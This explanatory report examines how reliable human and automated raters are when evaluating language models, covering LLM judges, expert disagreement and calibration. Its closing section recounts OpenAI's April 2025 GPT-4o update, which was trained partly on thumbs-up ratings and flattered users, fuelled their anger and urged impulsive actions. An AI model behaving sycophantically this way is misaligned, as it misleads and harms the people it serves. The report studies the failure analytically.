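All three gaps are statistically significant, but they cover only the comparisons in which a judge chose the same answer after the order was swapped. Jha had planned to use all the comparisons for the main analysis. When they are all included, the gaps shrink to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and two of the three could be due to chance.

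The judges were also inconsistent. Swapping the order of the answers reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of comparisons. When Jha changed only one judge's reply format, its verdict stayed the same on just 47.2% of 500 comparisons. A lean of a few points towards the crowd is small compared with these effects.

Nobody knows what causes the lean. Jha first suspected noise in the human labels, but noise should have produced a larger gap for the more consistent judges, and their gap was smaller. Jha withdrew the explanation, though three judges are too few to rule it out. The judges may have learned crowd tastes from their training, since developers usually buy preference data from crowd workers. Jha didn't know what data the judges had trained on, so couldn't test this.

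Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues had found a larger gap and suggested the same cause in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024). They asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare answers to 25 prompts in their field, then gave the same comparisons to lay people from Prolific. GPT-4, as the judge, agreed with the lay people 80% of the time in both fields. It agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, less often than the experts in each field agreed with each other (75% and 72%).

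GPT-4 and the experts also gave different reasons for their choices. GPT-4 tended to equate clarity with detail, whereas the experts often wanted fewer and simpler words. One psychologist liked a short answer because too much information might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The experts also objected to harmful advice that GPT-4 didn't flag.

All of these rates of agreement with GPT-4 are multiples of 4%, which suggests that each is a count out of 25 prompts. If so, GPT-4 agreed with lay people on 40 of 50 prompts and with experts on 31. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty, which is much weaker evidence than the p < 0.0001 that Szymanski and colleagues report. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by 4 points in each field, which may reflect a change on only one prompt per field.

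Automated judges may agree more closely with experts when the question is about a defined attribute. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), experts and crowd workers barely agreed on scores for summaries (0.247 at best, where 1 is perfect). The best automated judge reached 0.726 with the experts on whether a summary was consistent with its source, though agreement on fluency was poor. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) covers qualities of emotional support, such as how much an answer soothes the user. Two automated judges agreed with the average of two experts' scores, with kappas between 0.63 and 0.72.

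This pattern isn't dependable, so a developer using a split design can't count on automated judges to do some of the experts' work. When Szymanski and colleagues asked only which answer was more accurate, GPT-4 agreed with the psychologists 80% of the time and with the dietitians 56%.

In the best-known figures for automated judges, the judge agrees about equally with experts and crowd raters. Leaving out ties, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with their hired experts on 85% of first-turn comparisons and with Chatbot Arena's voters on 87%. The two groups saw different questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable. GPT-4 may also have influenced the experts' votes. When a labeller disagreed with GPT-4, the voting page displayed GPT-4's reasoning, and labellers were willing to change their choice in 34% of these cases.

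Even with the same experts, an LLM judge's agreement with them depends on how one combines their labels. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%.

An automated judge that resembles crowd workers may still be a poor substitute for end users. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), users compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one of which the model had written with access to stored facts about them. When users had a strong preference, they chose the personalised answer 45% of the time, while an automated judge chose it 67% of the time.

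### Would the same person choose again?

Ten of these users returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer 51 times, or 68%. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called the answer "much better", and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is too small for these figures to be precise. Although the users were judging answers to their own questions and should have known what they wanted, they agreed with themselves slightly less often than the InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another. Some of the disagreement between two raters may therefore come from each rater's own inconsistency.

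Larger datasets show the same problem. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for cases where one person had scored nearly identical material more than once. In PRISM, the collection of conversations on value-laden topics, scores for such pairs differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 cases (19.9%). For the median rater, the share was 56.4%. The two figures are compatible if a few raters supplied many of the consistent pairs. One person gave a model's ordinary greeting in reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

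In their other dataset, PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is without seeing an answer to it. A rater's scores for two similar prompts differed by at least 15 points in 35.7% of cases. This overstates the inconsistency, because in four of the seven pairs of prompts, one prompt was more harmful than the other. For the three pairs that meant the same thing, the scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in different words.

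Raters may answer simpler questions more consistently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two texts were and gave exactly the same score on 16 to 19 of 24 repeats, depending on the kind of similarity.

### What more raters can repair

If a rater's inconsistency is random, averaging several raters reduces it. A formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 predicts by how much:

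reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of raters and ρ is the reliability of one rater. If ρ is 0.3, the combined rating of five raters has a reliability of 5 × 0.3 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 1.5/2.2, or about 0.68.

The formula follows from treating reliability as the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between answers. With a reliability of 0.3, 3 parts in 10 of the variation come from real differences and 7 come from random error. Averaging five raters keeps the variation from real differences at 3 but divides the error variance by five, from 7 to 1.4. The new share is 3/(3 + 1.4), which is again 0.68.

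| Raters | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 21 | 0.90 |

The first few raters improve the label most. With two raters per group, as in MultiPref, the label would still be noisy if single raters were this unreliable. The formula assumes that raters are equally reliable and make independent errors.

Averaging over more raters reduces only random error, because systematic bias looks like a real difference between answers. Suppose two thirds of the seemingly real variation in scores comes from quality and one third from a preference for long answers. With enough raters, reliability approaches 1, but a third of the variation in the average score still comes from length. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collected preferences about advertisements in chatbot answers, reports a reliability of 0.966 to 0.975 between random halves of its data.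 A new sample of similar raters would probably give nearly the same result, whether or not these raters had overlooked something.

Inconsistency can bias scores in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are more lenient, so including them in the average would make prompts look less harmful. The scale's upper limit may explain part of the difference, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, dropping inconsistent raters could remove people with moderate views along with careless ones.

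## Psychiatrists who disagree about safe answers

Even experts who rate consistently may disagree because they have different ideas of what a good answer is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists score the same 360 language model answers to messages about mental health. The psychiatrists agreed poorly on every property, and in interviews each described a different view of what matters most in an answer.

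### How far apart the scores were

The researchers wrote messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, drinking and ADHD, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the person described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 answers. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scoring rubric and practising on other answers. Working alone, they then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight properties, without knowing which model had written it. A 5 is always the best score, so on the two harm scales it means no harm.

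| Property | Intraclass correlation | Krippendorff's alpha | Mean, A | Mean, B | Mean, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
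| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every intraclass correlation is far below 0.5, the level under which Koo and Li call reliability poor. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a reliability of 0.9 on boundaries would require averaging the ratings of about 95 such psychiatrists. The figures for harm may be low partly because most answers got high scores, which left little real variation between them to detect.

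The negative alpha for boundaries needs some explanation. Krippendorff's alpha compares two amounts of disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the typical gap between different raters' scores for the same answer. Expected disagreement is the typical gap between any two scores in the whole pool, regardless of rater or answer. An alpha of −0.203 means that the psychiatrists' scores for the same answer were about 20% further apart than scores drawn at random from that pool.

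Jafari and colleagues write that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low, which suggests that they ranked the answers in opposite orders. But a constant gap between raters' scores can also make alpha negative. Suppose one rater scores three answers 4, 4 and 5, and another ranks them identically but scores them 2, 2 and 3. The squared gap between the two raters' scores is 4 for each answer, while the average squared gap between any two of the six scores is 2.93, so alpha is 1 − 4/2.93, or −0.36. A constant gap probably explains much of the result for boundaries. The intraclass correlation is slightly positive, so the psychiatrists had a weak tendency to rank the answers alike, but A's average was 1.69 points above C's.

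Disagreement also varied with the subject. For answers about suicidal thoughts, a psychiatrist's score was on average 0.60 points from the mean of the three psychiatrists' scores, compared with 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, although hallucinations were level with suicide in their figures. The differences between subjects are small, and each average covers only 36 answers. Still, seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm, which made up a fifth of all the answers.

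### Three ideas of a good answer

In the interviews, psychiatrist A said the first question was whether an answer could hurt someone. An answer that avoided harm generally passed, even if it offered little else. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and objected to answers "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". C stressed that advice suited to one culture may be wrong for another. Because anyone could be reading, C wanted the model to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional.

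C's scores for boundaries fit this rule closely. Few answers contained such a reminder, and C gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2. A was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

Suppose an answer recommends seeing a doctor, makes no diagnosis and never mentions that an AI wrote it. A would give it a 4 for boundaries and C would give it a 2. If B agreed with A, the average would be 3.3. In the rubric, a 3 means the answer has a partial disclaimer, such as "I'm not a doctor", but is a little too directive. This answer has no disclaimer and isn't too directive, so the average is wrong by everyone's standard.

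A language model trained on such averages wouldn't learn an equal mixture of the three outlooks either. Training depends on the differences between answers' scores, and C gave nearly every answer the same score for boundaries. A's and B's scores would therefore account for most of the differences, and C's objection that almost all the answers were inadequate would have little effect.

The rubric caused some of this disagreement by putting several properties on one scale. If they rated these separately, A and C would probably agree on whether the answer contains a statement that it comes from an AI, a recommendation to seek professional help, or a diagnosis. They would still disagree about how much a missing reminder matters, but a developer could see what they disagreed about.

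The harm scores fit the researchers' account less well. A 5 on those scales means no foreseeable harm, so C's high scores mean that C rated the answers as less harmful than the other two psychiatrists did. Jafari and colleagues read the scores as a sign that C saw more danger in the answers, which would match C's strictness elsewhere. If C had used the scale backwards, C would have meant that most answers were likely to cause death or irreversible harm, which is hard to believe.

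### Would more training settle it?

Jafari and colleagues argue that calibrating the raters better couldn't resolve these disagreements. The psychiatrists had already trained together, the interviews revealed different clinical philosophies rather than confusion, and no blood test can show which answer is right. They add that longer discussion might only produce conformity.

The study didn't test this. Ninety minutes is short compared with the four months the supplement tasters trained, and nobody rated the answers again after further discussion. The rubric was new, and the researchers say it needs more validation and that further calibration might help. Only one person held each outlook, so the study can't separate a culturally informed approach from C's personal habits.

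A trainer could correct at least part of the disagreement about boundaries. The rubric gives a 4 only to answers that clearly state the model's role, so C's strict reading is closer to the text than A's. If a trainer told A to follow the wording, A's and C's scores would probably move closer together.

Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so the study also can't show how much one psychiatrist's ratings would vary. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), nine experts from language research and the IT industry scored business proposals on six qualities, including technical soundness and innovativeness. When experts scored again about three months later, 37.5% of the repeated scores were the same, 25% were a point lower and 37.5% were a point higher. The paper doesn't give the number of repeated scores, and these percentages would fit as few as eight.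 Still, they show that a one-point gap between two experts doesn't necessarily mean that they have different philosophies.

The interviews can't settle the matter either, because the experts described their criteria after scoring and, as Lin and colleagues note, may have invented reasons for scores they had already given. When the researchers adjusted a language model to imitate each expert, adding the expert's stated criteria to background information made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine. The experts may have left out much of what they did when scoring, or the adjustment method may have used their accounts badly.

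Some of the psychiatrists' results support the claim that they differed in outlook. C's scores follow a very regular pattern, which C's stated rule explains and careless rating wouldn't produce. C also gave much lower scores than A on boundaries and empathy but higher scores on both harm scales, so C wasn't just a harsher marker whose scores could be brought into line with A's by adding a fixed number of points.

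Training could therefore probably make the psychiatrists' scores agree even if their opinions still differed. Psychiatrist A could learn to mark down every answer that lacks a reminder and still think the reminder was unnecessary. A's label would then reflect the rubric writer's rule rather than A's professional opinion of the answer, though this may be what a developer wants.

### Clinicians who agreed about suicide risk

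A company that wrote detailed rules got much better agreement on one of the subjects that had divided the psychiatrists. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested VERA-MH, a safety test for chatbots, on 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users, most of whom showed some risk of suicide. Three clinicians from a team of six judged each conversation on five questions, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it directed the user to human help.

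The clinicians filled in a form of 30 specific items rather than giving a general impression on each question. The most serious problem they marked determined whether the chatbot's behaviour counted as best practice, suboptimal or potentially harmful. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 across all five questions, compared with 0.147 for the psychiatrists across their eight properties.

The studies differed in many ways besides the form. Bentley's clinicians also got feedback on their agreement after every 30 conversations. They all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test and employed all the authors, so they may have shared policies and habits that other clinicians don't. The conversations ranged from no risk to immediate risk, which may have made some easy to judge. *VERA-MH* (2026), a later paper on the same test, attributes some of the agreement between clinicians and AI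 judges to narrower questions. To confirm that, the researchers would need to have the same people use both a broad form and a narrow one.

The rubric also settles the question that divided A and C by giving a "suboptimal" rating to a chatbot that fails to remind users that it is an AI. A clinician who thinks such reminders are pointless can still apply that rule, and will give the same rating as a colleague who thinks they are essential.

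Even with this form, the three clinicians were unanimous on only 75% of their verdicts. When two of them disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", because a single item could change a verdict from one to the other.

### Yes-or-no questions for physicians

HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of health advice, provides evidence from far more physicians, who read a model's answer and decide whether it meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. Each case was one answer judged on one criterion, usually by two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

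The physicians said yes 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, and kappa is only about 0.36.

In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a version adapted for Japan, pairs of physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 decisions. Raw agreement was slightly lower than in the original, but kappa was higher, at 0.51, because chance agreement was only about 50%. As far as different statistics and subjects can be compared, physicians agreed better on these criteria than the psychiatrists did on their scales, but both figures are below McHugh's minimum of 0.60.

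HealthBench's physicians differed little in overall strictness. Differences in how often they said yes accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their decisions, while the criterion they were judging accounted for 15.8%. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for each physician being strict on some criteria and lenient on others, as people with different outlooks might be, this accounted for about half of the variation previously attributed to the criterion.

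They treat the remaining 81.8% as disagreement specific to each case. That overstates the disagreement, because the 81.8% also includes real differences between answers that physicians agree on. It also includes physicians' inconsistency with themselves, which can't be separated out because no physician judged the same case twice. A study of pathologists that Borgohain and Mariathas cite suggests this inconsistency could be large. When pathologists looked again at breast biopsies with atypical cells, a borderline finding, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

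Disagreement caused by missing information may be easier to fix. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the user's message was ambiguous or left out something relevant, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where the uncertainty was in medicine itself. Psychiatrist B described the same difficulty in rating answers, saying "I might imagine a different person than you do." Telling raters more about the user might therefore reduce some disagreements that look like differences of outlook. The effect is uncertain, since unclear messages may also have come with harder criteria, and ambiguous or missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

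### Narrow questions and broad ones

If narrow questions make experts more reliable, experts should also agree more on facts than on taste. In *MATRI* (2026), a study of a maternal health assistant, three medical professionals agreed moderately on whether answers were correct (weighted kappa 0.45) but hardly at all on how well they communicated (0.14). The study included only 59 answers, and all three experts rated just 18 of them.

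The psychiatrists didn't follow this pattern. They agreed less on correctness than on active listening, which sounds more like a matter of taste. But the rubric defined correctness broadly, by clinical evidence, professional experience and common sense, and reserved its lowest score for errors that risk harm. Two psychiatrists could agree that a statement was false and still score the answer differently because they disagreed about how dangerous it was.

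Lin and colleagues suggest that experts' judgements are easier to imitate when the evidence is in the text. Their language model matched the experts' exact scores 36% of the time for technical soundness and 4% for innovativeness. These figures measure how well the model imitated each expert, not how well the experts agreed. On any scale with fewer than 25 points, always giving an expert's most common score would match more than 4% of the time, so the low figure reflects a failure of the model and is little evidence about the experts' consistency. But the model also did well on market size (34%), which usually takes knowledge from outside the proposal to judge.

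Experts can still interpret specific criteria differently. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 yes-or-no decisions about Chinese medical answers. The worst disagreements it describes often involved plausible answers that only implied a key point, such as when to seek emergency care. One physician may give credit for the implication while another wants the point stated, much as A and C differed over reminders. Instructions can settle such cases by specifying whether an implied point counts.

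Expert labels are therefore most likely to be reliable when the question is about something the rater can find in the answer or check against a source, and when the instructions cover borderline cases. Even then, the questions may leave out something important, as the attorneys' lists in *JudgmentBench* may have done.

Broad judgements of whether an answer is appropriate depend more on which experts a developer hires. Hiring more experts would give a better estimate of the profession's average opinion, but that average could still match nobody's idea of good care. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their outlook before they start and keeping their scores separate. A developer could then see which answers experts with each outlook favour, though someone would still have to choose between the outlooks when training a single model.

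## Confidence and accuracy among lay readers and physicians

If raters are more confident when they are right, a developer can improve a reward model by giving more weight to their confident judgements. In some preference datasets, raters record something close to confidence by marking whether one answer is much better than the other or only slightly better. *ResponseRank* (2025) proposes a way to train reward models on the strength of people's preferences. But if raters are confident for the wrong reasons, the extra weight can make the reward model worse.

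### Same choices, different confidence

Suppose Ana and Ben each compare 100 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair is correct and the other is wrong, and the correct one is longer in half the pairs. Ana and Ben make exactly the same choices and get 70 right, but they differ in how sure they say they are:

| Choice | Times made | Times right | Ana's confidence | Ben's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
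| The longer answer | 60 | 40 (67%) | 67% | 95% |
| The shorter answer | 40 | 30 (75%) | 75% | 60% |

Ana is perfectly calibrated. Ben is far too confident when he picks the longer answer and not confident enough when he picks the shorter one. The expected calibration error, a common measure of calibration, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of judgements with similar stated confidence, weighted by group size. Ana's error is 0 and Ben's is 0.6 × 0.28 + 0.4 × 0.15, or about 0.23.

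A developer can use raters' confidence as the target probability when training a reward model. If a rater is 95% sure of one of two answers, the model should predict a 95% chance that this answer wins the comparison and a 5% chance that the other does. The best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the average target for the correct answer.

Take the 50 pairs in which the wrong answer is longer. Ben picks the correct answer 30 times at 60% and the wrong one 20 times at 95%, so p is (30 × 0.60 + 20 × 0.05)/50, or 0.38. The gap is −0.49, which means that the wrong answer gets the higher score. These are the gaps for both kinds of pair (correct answer's score minus wrong answer's score):

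| Labels used in training | Correct answer is longer | Correct answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Choices alone | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| Choices with Ana's confidence | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Choices with Ben's confidence | 1.66 | −0.49 |

The choices alone favour length somewhat but still rank the correct answer first. Taking Ana's confidence into account removes the bias towards length, because she is less sure when she picks the longer answer. Ben's confidence strengthens the bias so much that a long wrong answer beats a short correct one. The same happens under a cruder scheme that counts "much better" as three votes and "slightly better" as one, where Ben's strong preferences give the long wrong answers 60 votes to 30.

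The harm comes from Ben's confidence depending on length, not from overconfidence itself. If he had said 95% every time, his calibration error would have been slightly larger (0.25), but the gaps would have been 1.21 and 0.36, close to those from the choices alone.

### How sure readers are of a model's answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can tell when a model is right. They recruited 301 Americans through Prolific and gave each of them 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation. Readers stated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

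The researchers also took each model's own confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which readers couldn't see. They compared the two with the calibration error and with a measure called AUC. For readers, AUC is the chance that they were surer of a randomly chosen correct answer than of a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the results for the 122 people who read the models' ordinary explanations:

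| Model | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, readers | AUC, model | AUC, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .104 | .264 | .751 | .589 |
| PaLM 2 | .154 | .291 | .746 | .602 |
| GPT-4o mini | .141 | .165 | .781 | .593 |

Readers were only slightly more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people consistently overestimate how accurate the models are. The overestimation is clear for the exam questions but less clear for trivia, where the readers' calibration error was barely larger than the model's.

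The choice of questions may also have made readers look more overconfident than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers picked questions to cover the full range of the model's confidence, which made the set unusually hard. GPT-4o mini answered 63% of the selected trivia questions correctly, compared with 85% of the 5,000 questions they came from. Someone who expected the model to be right 85% of the time would have been correct about trivia in general but overconfident in the experiment. The choice of questions can't explain the low AUC, which depends only on whether readers were surer of the correct answers than of the wrong ones.

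Most readers didn't know enough to check the exam answers. When the researchers asked readers for their own answers, 82% of responses matched the model's. Readers who had seen GPT-3.5's answers were right 51% of the time, about as often as GPT-3.5 itself (52%). The results therefore apply best to crowd raters judging subjects they don't know.

Readers who thought they knew a subject did no better than other readers. Those who expected to get more than half of similar questions right had an AUC of .600 with GPT-3.5, compared with .579 for the rest, and the two groups' calibration errors were nearly identical. But nobody tested what these readers actually knew, so the result is weak evidence about experts.

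### Longer explanations

The other 179 readers saw explanations that varied in length and expressed confidence. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest kind, at about 9 words, contained only the answer and a statement of whether the model was sure of it.

Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations. The Bayes factor for long against short explanations was 25, meaning the data were 25 times more likely if length affects confidence than if it doesn't. This measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. Longer explanations didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of .54 for long explanations and .57 for the shortest.

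This is better evidence about length than most comparisons of long and short answers, because the answer itself stayed the same. However, the long explanations contained reasons as well as extra words. Trusting someone more because they can give reasons is sensible, but these models could also give plausible reasons for wrong answers.

Readers also trusted answers more when the model's wording expressed certainty, much as crowd raters found fewer errors in assertive answers. Requesting a particular wording sometimes changed the content too. When GPT-3.5 was asked for a short, unsure explanation of a correct physics answer, it ended by recommending a different option.

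Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if models hedged only when their internal confidence was low. They kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. The readers' AUC rose to between .652 and .694, and their calibration error fell for all three models. The researchers had chosen the cut-offs for low and high confidence to get good results on the same data, which inflates these figures. For GPT-3.5, the average over all the cut-offs they tried was .649, still above the .589 for ordinary explanations.

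Honest hedging by the language model could therefore make readers' confidence more informative, but most of the information would come from the model itself. A developer who trained a reward model on that confidence would mainly recover what the language model had already computed about its own answers.

### Trust in medical answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. The researchers gave these verdicts 3, 2 and 1 points and called an answer "high accuracy" if its total was at least 10 out of 12. They classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low.

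In the main experiment, 96 people recruited online each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them. The answers came from a pool of 30 by doctors, 30 high-accuracy ones by GPT-3 and 30 low-accuracy ones. The journal *NEJM AI* later published the study as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025). The preprint gives these averages, with all but the first on a scale from 1 to 5:

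| Answer | Called valid | Trustworthy | Complete and satisfactory | Would follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 | 3.68 |

People trusted GPT-3's low-accuracy answers almost as much as its high-accuracy ones. The difference was 0.20 points, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They were also about as willing to follow the advice in low-accuracy answers as in doctors' answers, and the differences in willingness could be due to chance.

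A lay reader's approval of a GPT-3 answer was weak evidence that the answer was accurate. The pool held equal numbers of high- and low-accuracy GPT-3 answers, and an answer that a reader called valid had about a 52% chance of being high accuracy (95/(95 + 87)), compared with 50% for an answer picked at random. Readers called GPT-3 answers invalid less often, but when they did, there was about a 72% chance that the answer was low accuracy.

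However, the "low accuracy" category includes answers that no physician called inaccurate, since three verdicts of "maybe" and one "yes" add up to 9. The physicians may also have been harsh on GPT-3 because they knew it had written the answers. Three of them later rated the doctors' answers too, and scored GPT-3 significantly lower on accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians, who didn't know the source, found no significant difference on any of these measures. Because the two groups were different people, knowing the source may not fully explain the difference in their ratings. But if some of the low-accuracy answers were in fact accurate, lay readers were less gullible than the table suggests.

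The doctors' answers were also hard to read. One began "2 difficulties with: this question". Readers rated their understanding of the doctors' answers at 3.97, compared with 4.48 for low-accuracy GPT-3 answers. Bad writing may partly explain why readers trusted the doctors less.

These ratings measure calibration only loosely, because trust differs from a stated probability of being right. Another experiment in the study measured calibration more directly by asking 98 people to guess whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and to say how confident they were. They were right about half the time, and their average confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

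Feedback may help with this kind of overconfidence. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people guessed which of two texts an AI had written. Those who were never told whether they were right made the most errors when they were most confident, and did worse than chance on those guesses. Those who got feedback did much better when they were most confident. A company could give its raters similar feedback on answers with known errors, though recognising an AI's style is a different skill from finding mistakes.

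Confidence can be informative even without feedback. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judged arguments that contained logical fallacies. They were more confident about slippery-slope arguments and appeals to the majority, which they tended to recognise as fallacious, than about hasty generalisations, which they more often missed. This comparison is between types of fallacy, so it doesn't show whether each person was more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

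### Are experts better calibrated?

There is very little direct evidence on how well calibrated experts are when they rate model answers. The physicians in Shekar and colleagues' study could choose "maybe", but that might mean they were unsure or that the answer they were rating was partly right. Either way, it does not give a level of confidence to compare with their accuracy.

The closest evidence is about physicians' confidence in their own work. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), primary-care physicians with less than five years' experience drafted assessments and treatment plans and rated their confidence in them. They were clearly overconfident, and their confidence didn't predict how complete independent raters found the drafts. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants were less confident overall, and their confidence matched the independent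 ratings better. Physicians could be better calibrated when they rate a model's answer, because people may be less attached to an answer that a model wrote, but this isn't a safe assumption.

Measuring experts' calibration also requires a reliable standard of correctness, which experts may not agree on. *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medicines, had three evaluators with different levels of experience check the same 70 chatbot answers. The beginner found factual errors in 45.7% of them, the advanced evaluator in 32.9% and the expert in 55.7%. An evaluator who was 90% sure of each verdict would look well calibrated by one colleague's standard and overconfident by another's. Yet all three agreed that a physician's answer was better than the chatbot's in at least 67 of the 70 cases, so they could agree on which answer was better even when they disagreed about the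 chatbot's errors.

Researchers can more easily check whether strong preferences predict agreement. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which raters mark how strongly they prefer an answer. The researchers held back one rater's judgement at a time and looked at pairs on which all the remaining raters preferred the same answer. The stronger those preferences were, the more likely the held-back rater was to agree. This suggests that strength labels contain some information, as does the earlier finding that ChatGPT users repeated "much better" choices more often than "slightly better" ones. But the result doesn't establish calibration, as the researchers warn, because raters who all felt strongly about long answers would pass the same test.

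Strong preferences don't guarantee agreement. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), MultiPref's raters disagreed about which answer was better on about 39% of pairs, not counting disagreements in which nobody had more than a slight preference. Since MultiPref records how strongly both experts and crowd workers preferred an answer, researchers could use it to compare how well each group's strong preferences predict agreement. Testing whether experts are surer when they are right would require pairs with a known correct answer.

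## User approval as a training signal: GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so users' tastes may have helped cause the problem. The company described what happened in a short post at the end of April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and more fully on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

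### How the update reached users

OpenAI trains its models on several weighted rewards at once. These measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec (the company's written rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like them. OpenAI believes that the changes in the April update, taken together, weakened its main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

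Before the launch, OpenAI tested the update on sets of prompts, with generally good results. It also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. But some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. These testers are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well and spend a lot of time with each new model, so they are closer to a trained panel than to domain experts. They worried about tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it.

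The company therefore had to decide whether the favourable numbers outweighed a few people's unease about the update. It launched the update because users had responded well to it, and later said this was the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should get more of them whether or not its answers have improved. The other measures, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, also depend on what users like.

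OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong. The model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. That night OpenAI changed the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives with each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

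OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also said it would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. In its first post, OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. That would help only if people tire of flattery.

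### What the case leaves open

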